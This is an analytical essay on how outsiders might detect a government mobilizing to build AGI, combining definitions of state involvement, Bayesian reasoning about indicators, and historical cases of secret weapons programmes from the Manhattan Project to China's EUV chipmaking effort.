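# Leading indicators that a government is mobilizing for AGI

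## What counts as a state AGI effort, and what counts as an indicator of one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, while governments mostly buy models, write rules and court investment. A government could also decide to direct the work itself. It might announce that decision or hide it for years, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs.

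A hidden effort still needs researchers, chips, electricity, money and legal powers, and other people may notice when it draws on them. Someone who reads only open sources (laws, budgets, company filings, job notices, the press) may therefore be able to see the effort form. A government is mobilizing for AGI when it commits money, people, computing power and legal authority to getting AGI built under its direction. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if mobilization is under way than if it is not. A leading indicator is one that outsiders can see before the government announces the effort or gets results from it.

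A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a former frontier lab engineer who writes as jhallard counts three or four private ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI, with Chinese competitors about seven months behind in early 2026. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run the models.

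People use the term AGI loosely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses a weaker definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Models on sale in late 2026 arguably meet the weaker definition already, in which case a ministry would have an AGI programme just by subscribing to one. AI that meets the strict definition is still a goal. An official who talks about AGI may mean either, so the word in a speech or budget request is weak evidence of a state AGI effort without details of the system being funded.

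### The range of state involvement

The state is least involved when it is only a customer. In July 2025, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, Anthropic became the first frontier company allowed to run its models on classified US government networks. The state can also be a regulator. In June 2026, Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, which came as a shock in Europe. A less restrictive executive order from the same period rejected licensing and offered labs a voluntary 30-day channel through which the government could examine a model before release.

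Soft nationalization goes beyond ordinary regulation in that the state controls private AI companies through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, gives the most detailed recent account and treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. Its American path starts with visibility, which includes mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The next stage is conditional permission, in which the government gets a say over risky deployments and the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is operational integration, which involves classified development streams, secure facilities, and state-directed allocation of capacity, hardware and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if all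 this fails or a crisis hits.

jhallard has a shorter ladder of access, direction and control, and a thought experiment that shows why a state might keep climbing it. The Pentagon obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within a quarter the model has fallen behind, so it demands the newest one. That model refuses some military tasks, and the refusals sit in the weights, where no contract clause can reach them. So the Pentagon compels the lab to train a different version. At this point the government has stopped choosing among products and started to decide what the lab makes.

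A directed consortium goes further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, described one in 2024 in *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, which forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, and a joint venture of cloud providers, labs and government would do the work. The arrangement is modelled on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The state-run crash programme is at the far end, where a government accepts high cost and waste to reach one technical goal quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse studies a similar case, a single US project under direct government control, and places it at the extreme end of the spectrum but takes no view on how likely it is.

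China fits this range awkwardly. The Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering", because Beijing already has model registration, data rules, party channels, state-owned partners and influence over who gets compute. It can make a private lab serve national purposes "without changing the nameplate on the door", and it has reasons to hold back, since a lab that loses its best engineers to bureaucracy is not worth much. Observers should therefore judge the two countries against different baselines, since mandatory model registration would be a major change in the United States but is already routine in China.

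Mobilization begins when a government, with AGI as the aim, starts to decide what a lab builds next and supplies or reserves the means to build it. Reading test results, delaying a release or cutting off foreign customers doesn't count, because these actions govern models the company had already chosen to make. On the Cairo Review's path, mobilization begins midway through operational integration. Heavy Pentagon purchasing doesn't qualify, but a classified development stream does if officials allocate its compute and AGI is the stated target.

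Ownership is a poor guide to whether a state is mobilizing for AGI. Aschenbrenner's consortium would be mobilization even though the companies would stay in private hands. A government could also fully nationalize AI companies without any race to AGI. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes that Washington take over the two companies if they fail financially and run them as national labs for the public benefit.

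### Four rival explanations

Most traces of mobilization have duller possible causes, and an observer has to hold each trace up against them.

One is safety or security regulation. In June 2026, the government restricted access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered ready for release. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed they knew of a way around the model's safeguards, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business, while Anthropic held that the problem was limited. Several agencies seem to have improvised the decision. The government exercised real power over a frontier lab, but it did so to restrain a model, which a government in a hurry to get AGI would not obviously want to do.

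Counter-espionage is harder to distinguish from mobilization. Anyone who copies a model's trained weights has the model, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them. Background checks, guarded buildings and intelligence officers at a lab could therefore mean only that Washington wants to keep Chinese spies out, or they could be groundwork for a state AGI effort. Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese infiltration to be a major part of what triggers a government project, so a protective measure one year might become part of mobilization the next without looking any different.

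Ordinary procurement is not an indicator of a state AGI effort, because an agency that wants the best available tool will seek it out whether or not anyone has decided to build AGI. Early in 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic publicly fell out over military use of the company's models. Anthropic had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. Despite this escalation, the dispute was about the terms on which a customer could use an existing product. The National Security Agency is also reportedly using an existing product, Anthropic's Mythos model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

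Industrial policy is the remaining category, and it accounts for much of what China does openly. The Chinese agency that supervises central state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in compute, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchase of computing services. The declared purpose is the economic one of spreading AI through industry, services and science. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is also industrial policy, and President Trump's interest in public stakes in AI labs may be too.

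These explanations are compatible with mobilization and with one another. A single order can protect weights from theft, help domestic chipmakers and prepare for a state project. An observer needs to know how often the more ordinary causes would produce the same evidence on their own.

### Conditions that somebody could check

"Is there a Manhattan Project for AI?" is a bad question, because people who agree on every fact can answer it differently. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren 2026), published on the website UnHerd on 1 September 2026, answers yes in its title. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), published four weeks later, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That phrase conveys a goal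 but specifies no sum of money or chain of command, so it can't be used to establish whether Congress has done what the commission asked.

The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini complained of the same vagueness in AI forecasts. No event could refute the claim that "AIs can never reason", whereas the claim that AI will never beat a human at Go can be proved wrong. So in *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wrote about 30 questions whose answers would become known over time. One was about a state project, and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, copied it as *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*.

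The criteria there cover any government investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project, the nationalization of a lab worth more than $10 billion, or a forced merger of several smaller ones. Scattered research grants don't count, whatever their total. The drawback is that the project need not aim at AGI. One for AI safety or any other AI-related purpose would qualify, as would the rescue that Schneier and Sanders propose. But a government that directed three labs through separate contracts, with each firm keeping its name and owners, might never meet the criteria, because there would be no single project. The word "public" in the title also leaves it unclear whether a secret project would count.

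A second Manifold question, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, is too narrow, in contrast to the first. It turns Aschenbrenner's forecast into three requirements. A US government project must move at least 200 researchers to a secure location, be primarily a national security project, and involve a trillion dollars of spending on compute before the question closes. This test would not mistake a bailout for a race, but it would miss nearly everything else, including a Chinese effort of any size, an American one that costs $200 billion, and one whose researchers get security clearances but keep working in San Francisco. The spending requirement would also be met late, since a project could be two years old and already irreversible before it had spent that much. One commenter on the site noted that such projects tend to be secret, so a "no" would be open to dispute.

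RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants play advisers to the US president. They receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. This is an unusually clear specification of a state AGI effort because it includes a decision, a sum, a goal and a date. But it describes what a well-placed spy might report, and outsiders will rarely see the decision. In the next turn of the game, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support, so a lab as well as a ministry can initiate mobilization.

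The sums in these versions run from $10 billion to $200 billion to a trillion, a hundredfold spread, which suggests that money alone is the wrong thing to hang the definition on. Four conditions together do better:

1. A government decision sets AGI as the target, under whatever name officials give it.
2. Officials can decide what at least one frontier-scale team trains next, and a contract, order or statute backs them if the company's managers object.
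3. The state has committed at least $10 billion, or the equivalent in kind, under one line of command, which may run through several companies.
4. A team able to train a frontier model, with the compute to do it, is working on the target.

The $10 billion floor is a convention meant to exclude pilot projects. It is low by industry standards, since jhallard puts labs' existing commitments to buy compute at billions to tens of billions of dollars. Nothing in the list depends on a secure site, ownership or publicity. Outsiders may be unable to verify the government's decision at the time, but whether it was made is a fact that archives or memoirs could later establish, so an estimate made now can be right or wrong.

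### The warning method

Intelligence services have long faced a similar problem with war. A government that plans an attack hides the plan, but it has to do certain things before it can attack. From about 1948, American agencies listed actions that the Soviet Union might take before starting hostilities, and the analyst Cynthia Grabo later wrote the classic account of how to use such lists. The technique is called indications and warning. Analysts start with what any state must do to go to war: supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. They add what they know of the country's doctrine and its conduct in earlier crises. They then break down a broad step such as "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen specific acts that someone in the field might notice. *Combating Surprise*, a 2022 article in the CIA's journal, restates the idea as a pathway of steps leading to a future event,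 with the emphasis on what people do.

Analysts have already applied the method to AI. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a prototype "watchboard" to track Chinese work that might lead to general AI, using data on people, institutions and research in machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to the danger that AI systems escape human control. It includes a scale of warning levels and distinguishes indicators, which are possible signs, from indications, which are documented signs.

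For a state AGI effort the same reasoning runs from needs to steps to traces.

| The effort needs | So it must | Outsiders might see | A common rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | recruit or assign researchers and vet them | job notices that require clearances; well-known researchers who change employer or go quiet | counter-espionage |
| Compute | reserve chips, sites and electricity | construction, grid applications, other buyers' late deliveries | industrial policy |
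| Money | win an appropriation or hide the spending in a larger account | new budget lines, odd growth in old ones | ordinary procurement |
| Legal authority | issue orders, sign contracts, set up an office | statutes, published orders, lawsuits | safety or security regulation |
| Secrecy | classify results and restrict who may discuss them | papers that stop appearing | counter-espionage |

A list of indicators like this is easy to misuse. Even a major military crisis involves only a fraction of the actions on a full list, and good intelligence detects only a fraction of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops and whole missile regiments to Cuba without a rumour reaching the West from inside the country. American analysts noticed unusual activity because the force had to cross the sea. Counting the indicators observed doesn't produce a warning, since a few strong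 ones can outweigh many weak ones. Analysts also keep indicators on the list that they doubt they could detect, because they occasionally get lucky.

Military warning analysts learned to treat an extraordinary build-up of force as perhaps the best single sign of intent, because states do not normally pay for one without expecting to use it. This reasoning transfers badly to AGI because AI data centres, unlike armoured divisions, have a commercial market. Private companies would be building them at enormous scale even if no government cared about AGI, so a build-up of compute may reflect only commercial demand. Observers therefore have to estimate numerically how often a trace appears for reasons other than a state AGI effort.

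### How much a sign should move an estimate

The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an observation if mobilization is under way, divided by its probability if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when one works in odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer puts the probability that a government is mobilizing at 10%, then sees a sign that appears in 60% of governments that are mobilizing and 20% of those that are not. Out of 100 such governments, 10 would be mobilizing and 90 would not. The sign would appear in 6 of the 10 and 18 of the 90. Of the 24 governments showing it, 6 would be mobilizing, so the probability rises to 25%. The sign triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, because it is three times as likely under mobilization.

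Suppose a more spectacular sign has a probability of 0.9 if a government is mobilizing and 0.75 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds go from 1 to 9 to 1.2 to 9, and the probability of mobilization rises from 10% to about 12%. The observer has learned almost nothing, even though the sign fits the theory. Something like this probably holds for the "Super Intelligence Force", whose four leaders President Trump named in October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. A president determined to pursue AGI might well create such a body, but so might one who only wanted to appear active on AI.

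The absence of a sign is also evidence. The earlier sign had a probability of 0.6 under mobilization and 0.2 otherwise. If an observer looks for it, the probability of not finding it is therefore 0.4 under mobilization and 0.8 otherwise. Not finding it halves the odds of mobilization to 0.5 to 9, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

These inputs are illustrative, and in real cases they will be judgments. The weakest is usually the probability of seeing the sign without mobilization, because it combines the four rival explanations and people forget to consider it. If the 0.2 in the first example should have been 0.4, because counter-espionage produces the sign more often than the observer realized, the result falls from 25% to about 14%. The Cairo Review describes governments making this sort of mistake. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington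 won't let a private company's scruples block a strategic technology, and American analysts often take Chinese steering as proof that Beijing's labs are effectively nationalized. Both sides see how well the evidence fits the alarming explanation but spend little time considering how often it would appear without mobilization.

Some events make a decision more likely without being traces of one, so they are grounds for raising the starting figure of 10% before looking at any traces. The same essay lists several that could push Washington toward tighter control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

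Secrecy makes an indicator less informative, whether or not outsiders see it. Suppose a government hides its work so well that outsiders would see the indicator 25% of the time if it were mobilizing and 20% of the time if it were not. Seeing the indicator then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Not seeing it gives a ratio of 0.75 / 0.8, or about 0.94, which lowers the estimated probability of mobilization from 10% to a little over 9%.

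## What outsiders could see of earlier secret programmes

An observer has to rely on history to estimate how often a trace appears with and without a secret programme behind it. The cases are few, and most come from the Second World War and the Cold War. They show which traces got out, how long after the decision to proceed, and who could have noticed them. They also include programmes that governments feared but that didn't exist, which a study of only well-kept secrets would leave out.

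### Counting from October 1941

According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, briefed President Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 on British findings that a uranium bomb was feasible. Roosevelt wanted speed, but for the time being he limited Bush to finding out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. He approved full-scale plants only on 28 December 1942. Gosling holds that no single decision created the project. The delays given here are counted from the October 1941 briefing. Counting from the later date would shorten each by about fourteen and a half months and make several negative, because the army sought the land, the silver and its first priority rating before Roosevelt had approved the plants that needed them.

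One trace, a silence in the physics journals about chain reactions, is older than either date. In the spring of 1939 the émigré physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold their results, but a group in Paris published anyway. By the middle of 1940 American physicists and journal editors had agreed to withhold such papers. The arrangement was about as voluntary as the review that some American cryptographers accepted forty years later. Bush's committee also blocked further articles on uranium. The government's first spending on the research, a few months earlier, was $6,000. The silence began about sixteen months before Roosevelt's decision and did not depend on it.

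Physicists in other branches also shared less of their work, and magazine readers could tell from press coverage that American physics had turned to war work. According to Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942), physicists read only 50 papers at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, where 150 or more was usual. Time also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice, and that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications.

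Outsiders found it much harder to tell what the physicists were making. Time magazine reported, apparently in 1941, that about 1,500 physicists, a quarter of the national total, were working on defence problems. Bush's committee wanted radar, proximity fuzes and anti-submarine devices as well as uranium research, so physicists missing from a conference programme could have been working on any of these.

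### Flerov and the silent journals

In July 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a note by Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak, reporting their discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to look for responses and found none. He also noticed that the well-known American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence was a sign of intense work abroad and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme. He wrote six months after Roosevelt's decision and four months before the army set up the Manhattan District to build the plants.

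Flerov was right, but somewhat lucky in his timing. The journals were just as silent on uranium in December 1940, when the United States had no bomb programme, so the same letter written then would have been a false alarm. An outsider could infer from the silence that somebody thought uranium worth hiding, but not when anyone had decided to build anything. Flerov's reasoning was still much stronger than a general observation that physicists were publishing less. He looked at one topic, which had been among the most exciting in the field, and at the few people who would normally have been competing to publish on it. Radar work might have taken some of them, but it was less likely to explain why they all dropped the subject at once.

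It is unclear how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on uranium work since the autumn of 1941. Moscow had both the letter and the spies' reports when it ordered its own research to resume in September 1942. German physicists had followed the same journals but seem not to have drawn Flerov's conclusion. The British held some of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where they reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief.

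### Ratings, silver and land

In wartime America, anyone ordering motors or machine tools needed a priority rating, which set the order's place in the factory's queue. According to the Manhattan District's internal history (1947), the project got its first rating, AA-3, in late July 1942, nine months after the decision. Although the president considered the project the most urgent in the country, the army valued AA-3 because other war construction had the same rating. The joint chiefs kept AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft and aircraft, so a building site with either rating would have stood out.

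When the army negotiated for $5 million of equipment from General Electric early in 1943, 80% of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 rating, so that rating gave little advantage. Since 26 September 1942, however, the project had had authority to assign AAA, the highest rating in the system, to single items that it could not otherwise get in time. The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, but a single liaison officer in Washington authorized them for this project, an arrangement that no other organization had. In the five months from October 1944, the project's engineering district accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA ratings, more than the rest of the army and more than the navy. A clerk who added up the certificates would have seen that the largest user of the top rating was an engineering district with a nondescript name.

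Buyers who lost out to a secret programme could also notice it. In early 1944 Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, needed seventy machine tools, and manufacturers were quoting four to six months for delivery. The liaison office found the tools in a Long Island aircraft factory whose contracts the navy was cancelling. It stationed an officer in the plant so that nobody else could take them, and kept army trucks ready outside. Navy officials who attended the meetings about the tools knew that some army project had remarkable influence, but could learn nothing more.

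Silver was the most distinctive trace. The electromagnets for one of the uranium plants needed more copper than the country could spare, so in August 1942, ten months after the decision, the army asked the Treasury for silver to use in the windings instead. According to the Manhattan District, the first estimate was about 6,000 tons and the final figure about 14,700, worth roughly $250 million. A few other war plants had borrowed silver, but only in very small amounts, and it is hard to think of an innocent project that would have needed so much. But only a few Treasury officials saw the request, and they had no way to infer from it that the army was working with uranium.

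Thousands of people saw the army acquire land for the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves took command of the project on 17 September 1942 and within two days moved to acquire the Tennessee site that became Oak Ridge. It covered about 59,000 acres, and about a thousand families had to leave, many at a few weeks' notice. Within a year of the decision, people throughout the valley knew that the army wanted their farms and wouldn't explain why. The army was also taking land for camps, airfields and munitions works all over the country, so neighbours could reasonably but wrongly assume that this site had a similar purpose.

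### The press and Congress

On 28 June 1943, twenty months after the decision, the Office of Censorship sent editors a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, heavy water or any of a list of elements that included uranium. According to The New York Review of Science Fiction (2017), the request went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The government could not make this request without revealing to the recipients which subject it wanted to hide.

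They mostly complied. In March 1944, however, the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and repeated rumours of chemical weapons and new explosives. That month *Astounding Science Fiction* also published a story about a uranium bomb, which its author had based on prewar publications. Investigators visited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, who argued that readers would notice if atomic stories suddenly disappeared. Flerov had noticed a similar disappearance of fission papers from physics journals.

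Funding was a different problem because Congress had to approve it. At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money approved for other purposes. In 1944 it needed more, and Congress authorized $800 million under the heading "expediting production". The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about the clause. Officials had briefed the Speaker and other House leaders that February, 28 months after Roosevelt's decision.

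Members of Congress beyond those eight knew that the project existed, though not what it was making. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote that he and General George Marshall had testified about the project in closed sessions. When he asked for large sums, Patterson had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations that they were for a secret project. Other members had heard gossip from constituents about waste and expensive housing. The sites had employed 120,000 people, recruiters had struggled to find enough labour, and there was what Patterson called "an air of mystery".

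Two members of Congress pressed hard for information. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending decided to inspect the plant at Pasco, Washington, but the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, talked Truman out of it in June 1943. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan paid for his own tours of military sites and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the army wouldn't let him in. By February 1945 he was threatening to demand an investigation. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, proposed to show him a rough breakdown of what the land, roads and housing had cost, hoping this would satisfy him for the time being.

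Truman and Engel had both detected an enormous secret project within forty months of its start, but both were looking for waste, and the evidence they had fitted waste quite well. The disappearance of fission papers from physics journals could have corrected them, but appropriators had no reason to read those journals, and the physicists who read them did not see the army's accounts. Soviet intelligence did better than any of these observers because it had informants inside the project.

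### Real programmes that outsiders missed or misdated

American officials already believed that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they did not know when it would have one. On 1 July 1949 a CIA estimate gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a first Soviet weapon and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. An American aircraft collected fallout from the test on 3 September, but a CIA paper of 20 September still gave mid-1953. Truman announced the explosion three days later.

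An indicator can confirm that a programme exists but reveal very little about how far along it is. The analysts did have evidence of the Soviet effort. They knew, for instance, that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany was supplying the Soviet Union with purified calcium, which chemists use to turn uranium compounds into metal. But they misjudged how much uranium ore the Soviet Union could find, and they seem to have underestimated how much work espionage had saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and outsiders got proof four years later, from the finished bomb.

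The United States at first failed to detect that Israel had a nuclear programme. France agreed in October 1957 to supply a reactor, and construction began soon afterwards near Dimona in the Negev desert. An Israeli official told the American ambassador that the site was a textile plant. The United States identified it as a nuclear reactor only in December 1960, just over three years after the agreement.

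A post-mortem for the US intelligence chiefs, dated 31 January 1961, found that the agencies could have known about Israel's Dimona reactor at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted and shared the information they already had. For example, American officials had heard in 1959 that Norway had sold heavy water to Israel. Reactors of the Dimona type need heavy water and few other buyers want it by the ton, so the sale was a strong sign that Israel was building one. Its significance was missed because no one responsible for monitoring Israeli weapons connected it with the reports of French engineers and construction in the desert.

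Biopreparat is the worst recorded case of outsiders missing a secret programme. The Soviet government set it up in 1973–74, shortly after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, and presented it as a civilian organization for drugs and vaccines. It did make these, but it also employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on plague, smallpox, anthrax and other agents for military use. Western governments learned what it was in October 1989, about fifteen years after its founding, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

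Outsiders had one major warning in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons site, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. The real explanation became official only in 1992. Even outsiders who correctly identified the cause would have suspected the Soviet army and missed Biopreparat, whose buildings, fermenters and staff all made sense for a pharmaceutical business. When a programme's equipment also has a large and genuine civilian use, outsiders can see it without recognising its purpose.

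### Programmes that governments imagined

The people who pushed for an American bomb thought they were racing Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and in 1939 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In 1941, as Gosling recounts, officials in Washington knew that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. This evidence was accurate, but it was as consistent with a research effort of moderate size as with a crash programme. By the middle of 1942 the German authorities had decided against attempting a bomb for the current war.

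Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham whose calculations with Otto Frisch had started the British work on an atomic bomb, looked for signs of a German project in published lecture lists. A German journal still printed the universities' physics lectures each term, and a crash programme would have to take physicists away from their teaching. According to his memoirs, nearly all of them were in their usual places and teaching their usual subjects, which suggested that Germany had no large project, though it might have a small one. The lists could have been out of date or faked, but faking them would have required German officials to guess that someone in Britain would check them. In the United States, by contrast, a quarter of the physicists had already gone to defence work.

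British intelligence came to much the same view by early 1944. Groves wanted proof. Alsos, an American mission that followed the armies into Europe, found it that November in papers German physicists had left in Strasbourg.

American estimates in the late 1950s greatly overstated the Soviet missile force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, and American estimates soon projected that it could have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. After searching for launch sites with reconnaissance satellites, the United States cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later gave the true number as four. Analysts had treated good evidence that the Soviet Union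 could build large rockets as evidence that it was building hundreds, though it could have launched Sputnik without a large missile force.

The KGB's Operation RYaN, named from the Russian for nuclear missile attack, was a false alarm that is instructive for anyone who makes lists of indicators. KGB leaders started it in 1981 because they feared a surprise American strike. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a checklist of twenty indicators, which Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who secretly worked for Britain, later published with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to watch blood donor centres and the price they paid for blood, although British donors are not paid.

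This looks like the same indications-and-warning method that American agencies used, but the KGB misapplied it. No one seems to have established a baseline for how often ministry lights stayed on late in an ordinary week. By Gordievsky's account, officers in London didn't believe an attack was coming, but they reported what Moscow had asked for because reporting nothing would have made them look slack. Moscow then read the reports as confirmation.

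Treating related signs as independent can greatly inflate an analyst's estimate. If each of twenty signs has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, an analyst who sees all twenty and treats them as independent gets a combined ratio of about 38, which raises a starting probability of 1% to 28%. But the signs aren't independent, because one ordinary cause, such as a budget crisis or a military exercise, can produce late lights, full car parks and busy officials together. Seeing all twenty may therefore be hardly stronger evidence than seeing one.

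In November 1983 NATO ran a command exercise, Able Archer, that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the Soviet fear of an attack was real and that American agencies had taken it too lightly. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war.

### Do false alarms start races?

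The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield argues that good and clever people in the 1940s and again in the 1950s became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy and campaigned for an all-out effort to win, when there was no race. He suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the perceived missile gap may have brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. Belfield fears that people who work on AI safety will one day perceive an "AGI gap" on similarly poor evidence and lend their authority to a national effort. His first piece of advice to them is to make sure that the race is real. He estimates that a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of the American economy at its peak, would cost about $84 billion a year.

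Evidence from the 1940s only partly supports him. Fear of Germany moved Szilard and Einstein to write to Roosevelt, but their letter produced a committee and $6,000. By Gosling's account, the turning point for the American effort came in the summer of 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years. When Roosevelt made his decision that October, Germany hadn't yet decided against a bomb, so his belief was unproven rather than false. It became false in 1942, and for two years hardly anyone in authority checked it.

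The project continued after Alsos had checked. In February 1945, three months after Strasbourg, Patterson put spending to date at $1.2 billion, and Gosling puts the total by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. If both figures are right, nearly half the money was spent after the original reason for the race had gone. Similarly, the United States had given its long-range missile programme top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the 1961 estimate had ended the belief in a missile gap. In both cases, a mistaken belief about a rival sped up a programme that had other causes, and correcting the belief did not slow the programme down.

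Governments have started races after accurate intelligence and unpleasant surprises as well as after false alarms, which makes it hard to treat mistakes as the cause. Flerov and the Soviet spies were right about the American atomic programme, and their warnings helped to start the Soviet one. The United States expected the Soviet bomb to take years longer than it did, and within five months of the 1949 Soviet test Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet biological weapons programme may have been a response to a false alarm, since Moscow seems to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended their programme in 1969.

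Belfield's history shows that misreading can contribute to a race that better information might have slowed or prevented, but not that misreading usually sets off races. It also shows that the information has to arrive early. Peierls's lecture lists were correct and easy to obtain, but they would have been most useful before the factories were built.

### China's chipmaking machine

A recent Chinese programme shares nearly every feature of the wartime ones. Making the most advanced AI chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The machine nearly filled a factory floor and had been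 running since early 2025. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

An engineer who had worked for ASML received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognized former colleagues who also had false names, and he was told to use those names at work. Outsiders were not supposed to know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei coordinated a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and kept its own teams isolated so that none knew what the others were doing. Staff on semiconductor teams often slept on site during the working week, and those with sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

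Reuters describes the prototype as the product of a six-year government initiative, and China began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, so exposure came about six years after the decision. The delay for the Shenzhen laboratory may be shorter, because nobody outside knows when it opened. The account relies on unnamed sources, and most of the details about the laboratory come from two of them. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

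A good deal was visible before then. Government policy documents offered recruits from abroad bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese staff in the Netherlands since at least 2020. All of this showed people and money going towards one narrow problem, the same sort of evidence that Flerov and Peierls had used. Even so, in April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years". Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cited a China watcher who blamed a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

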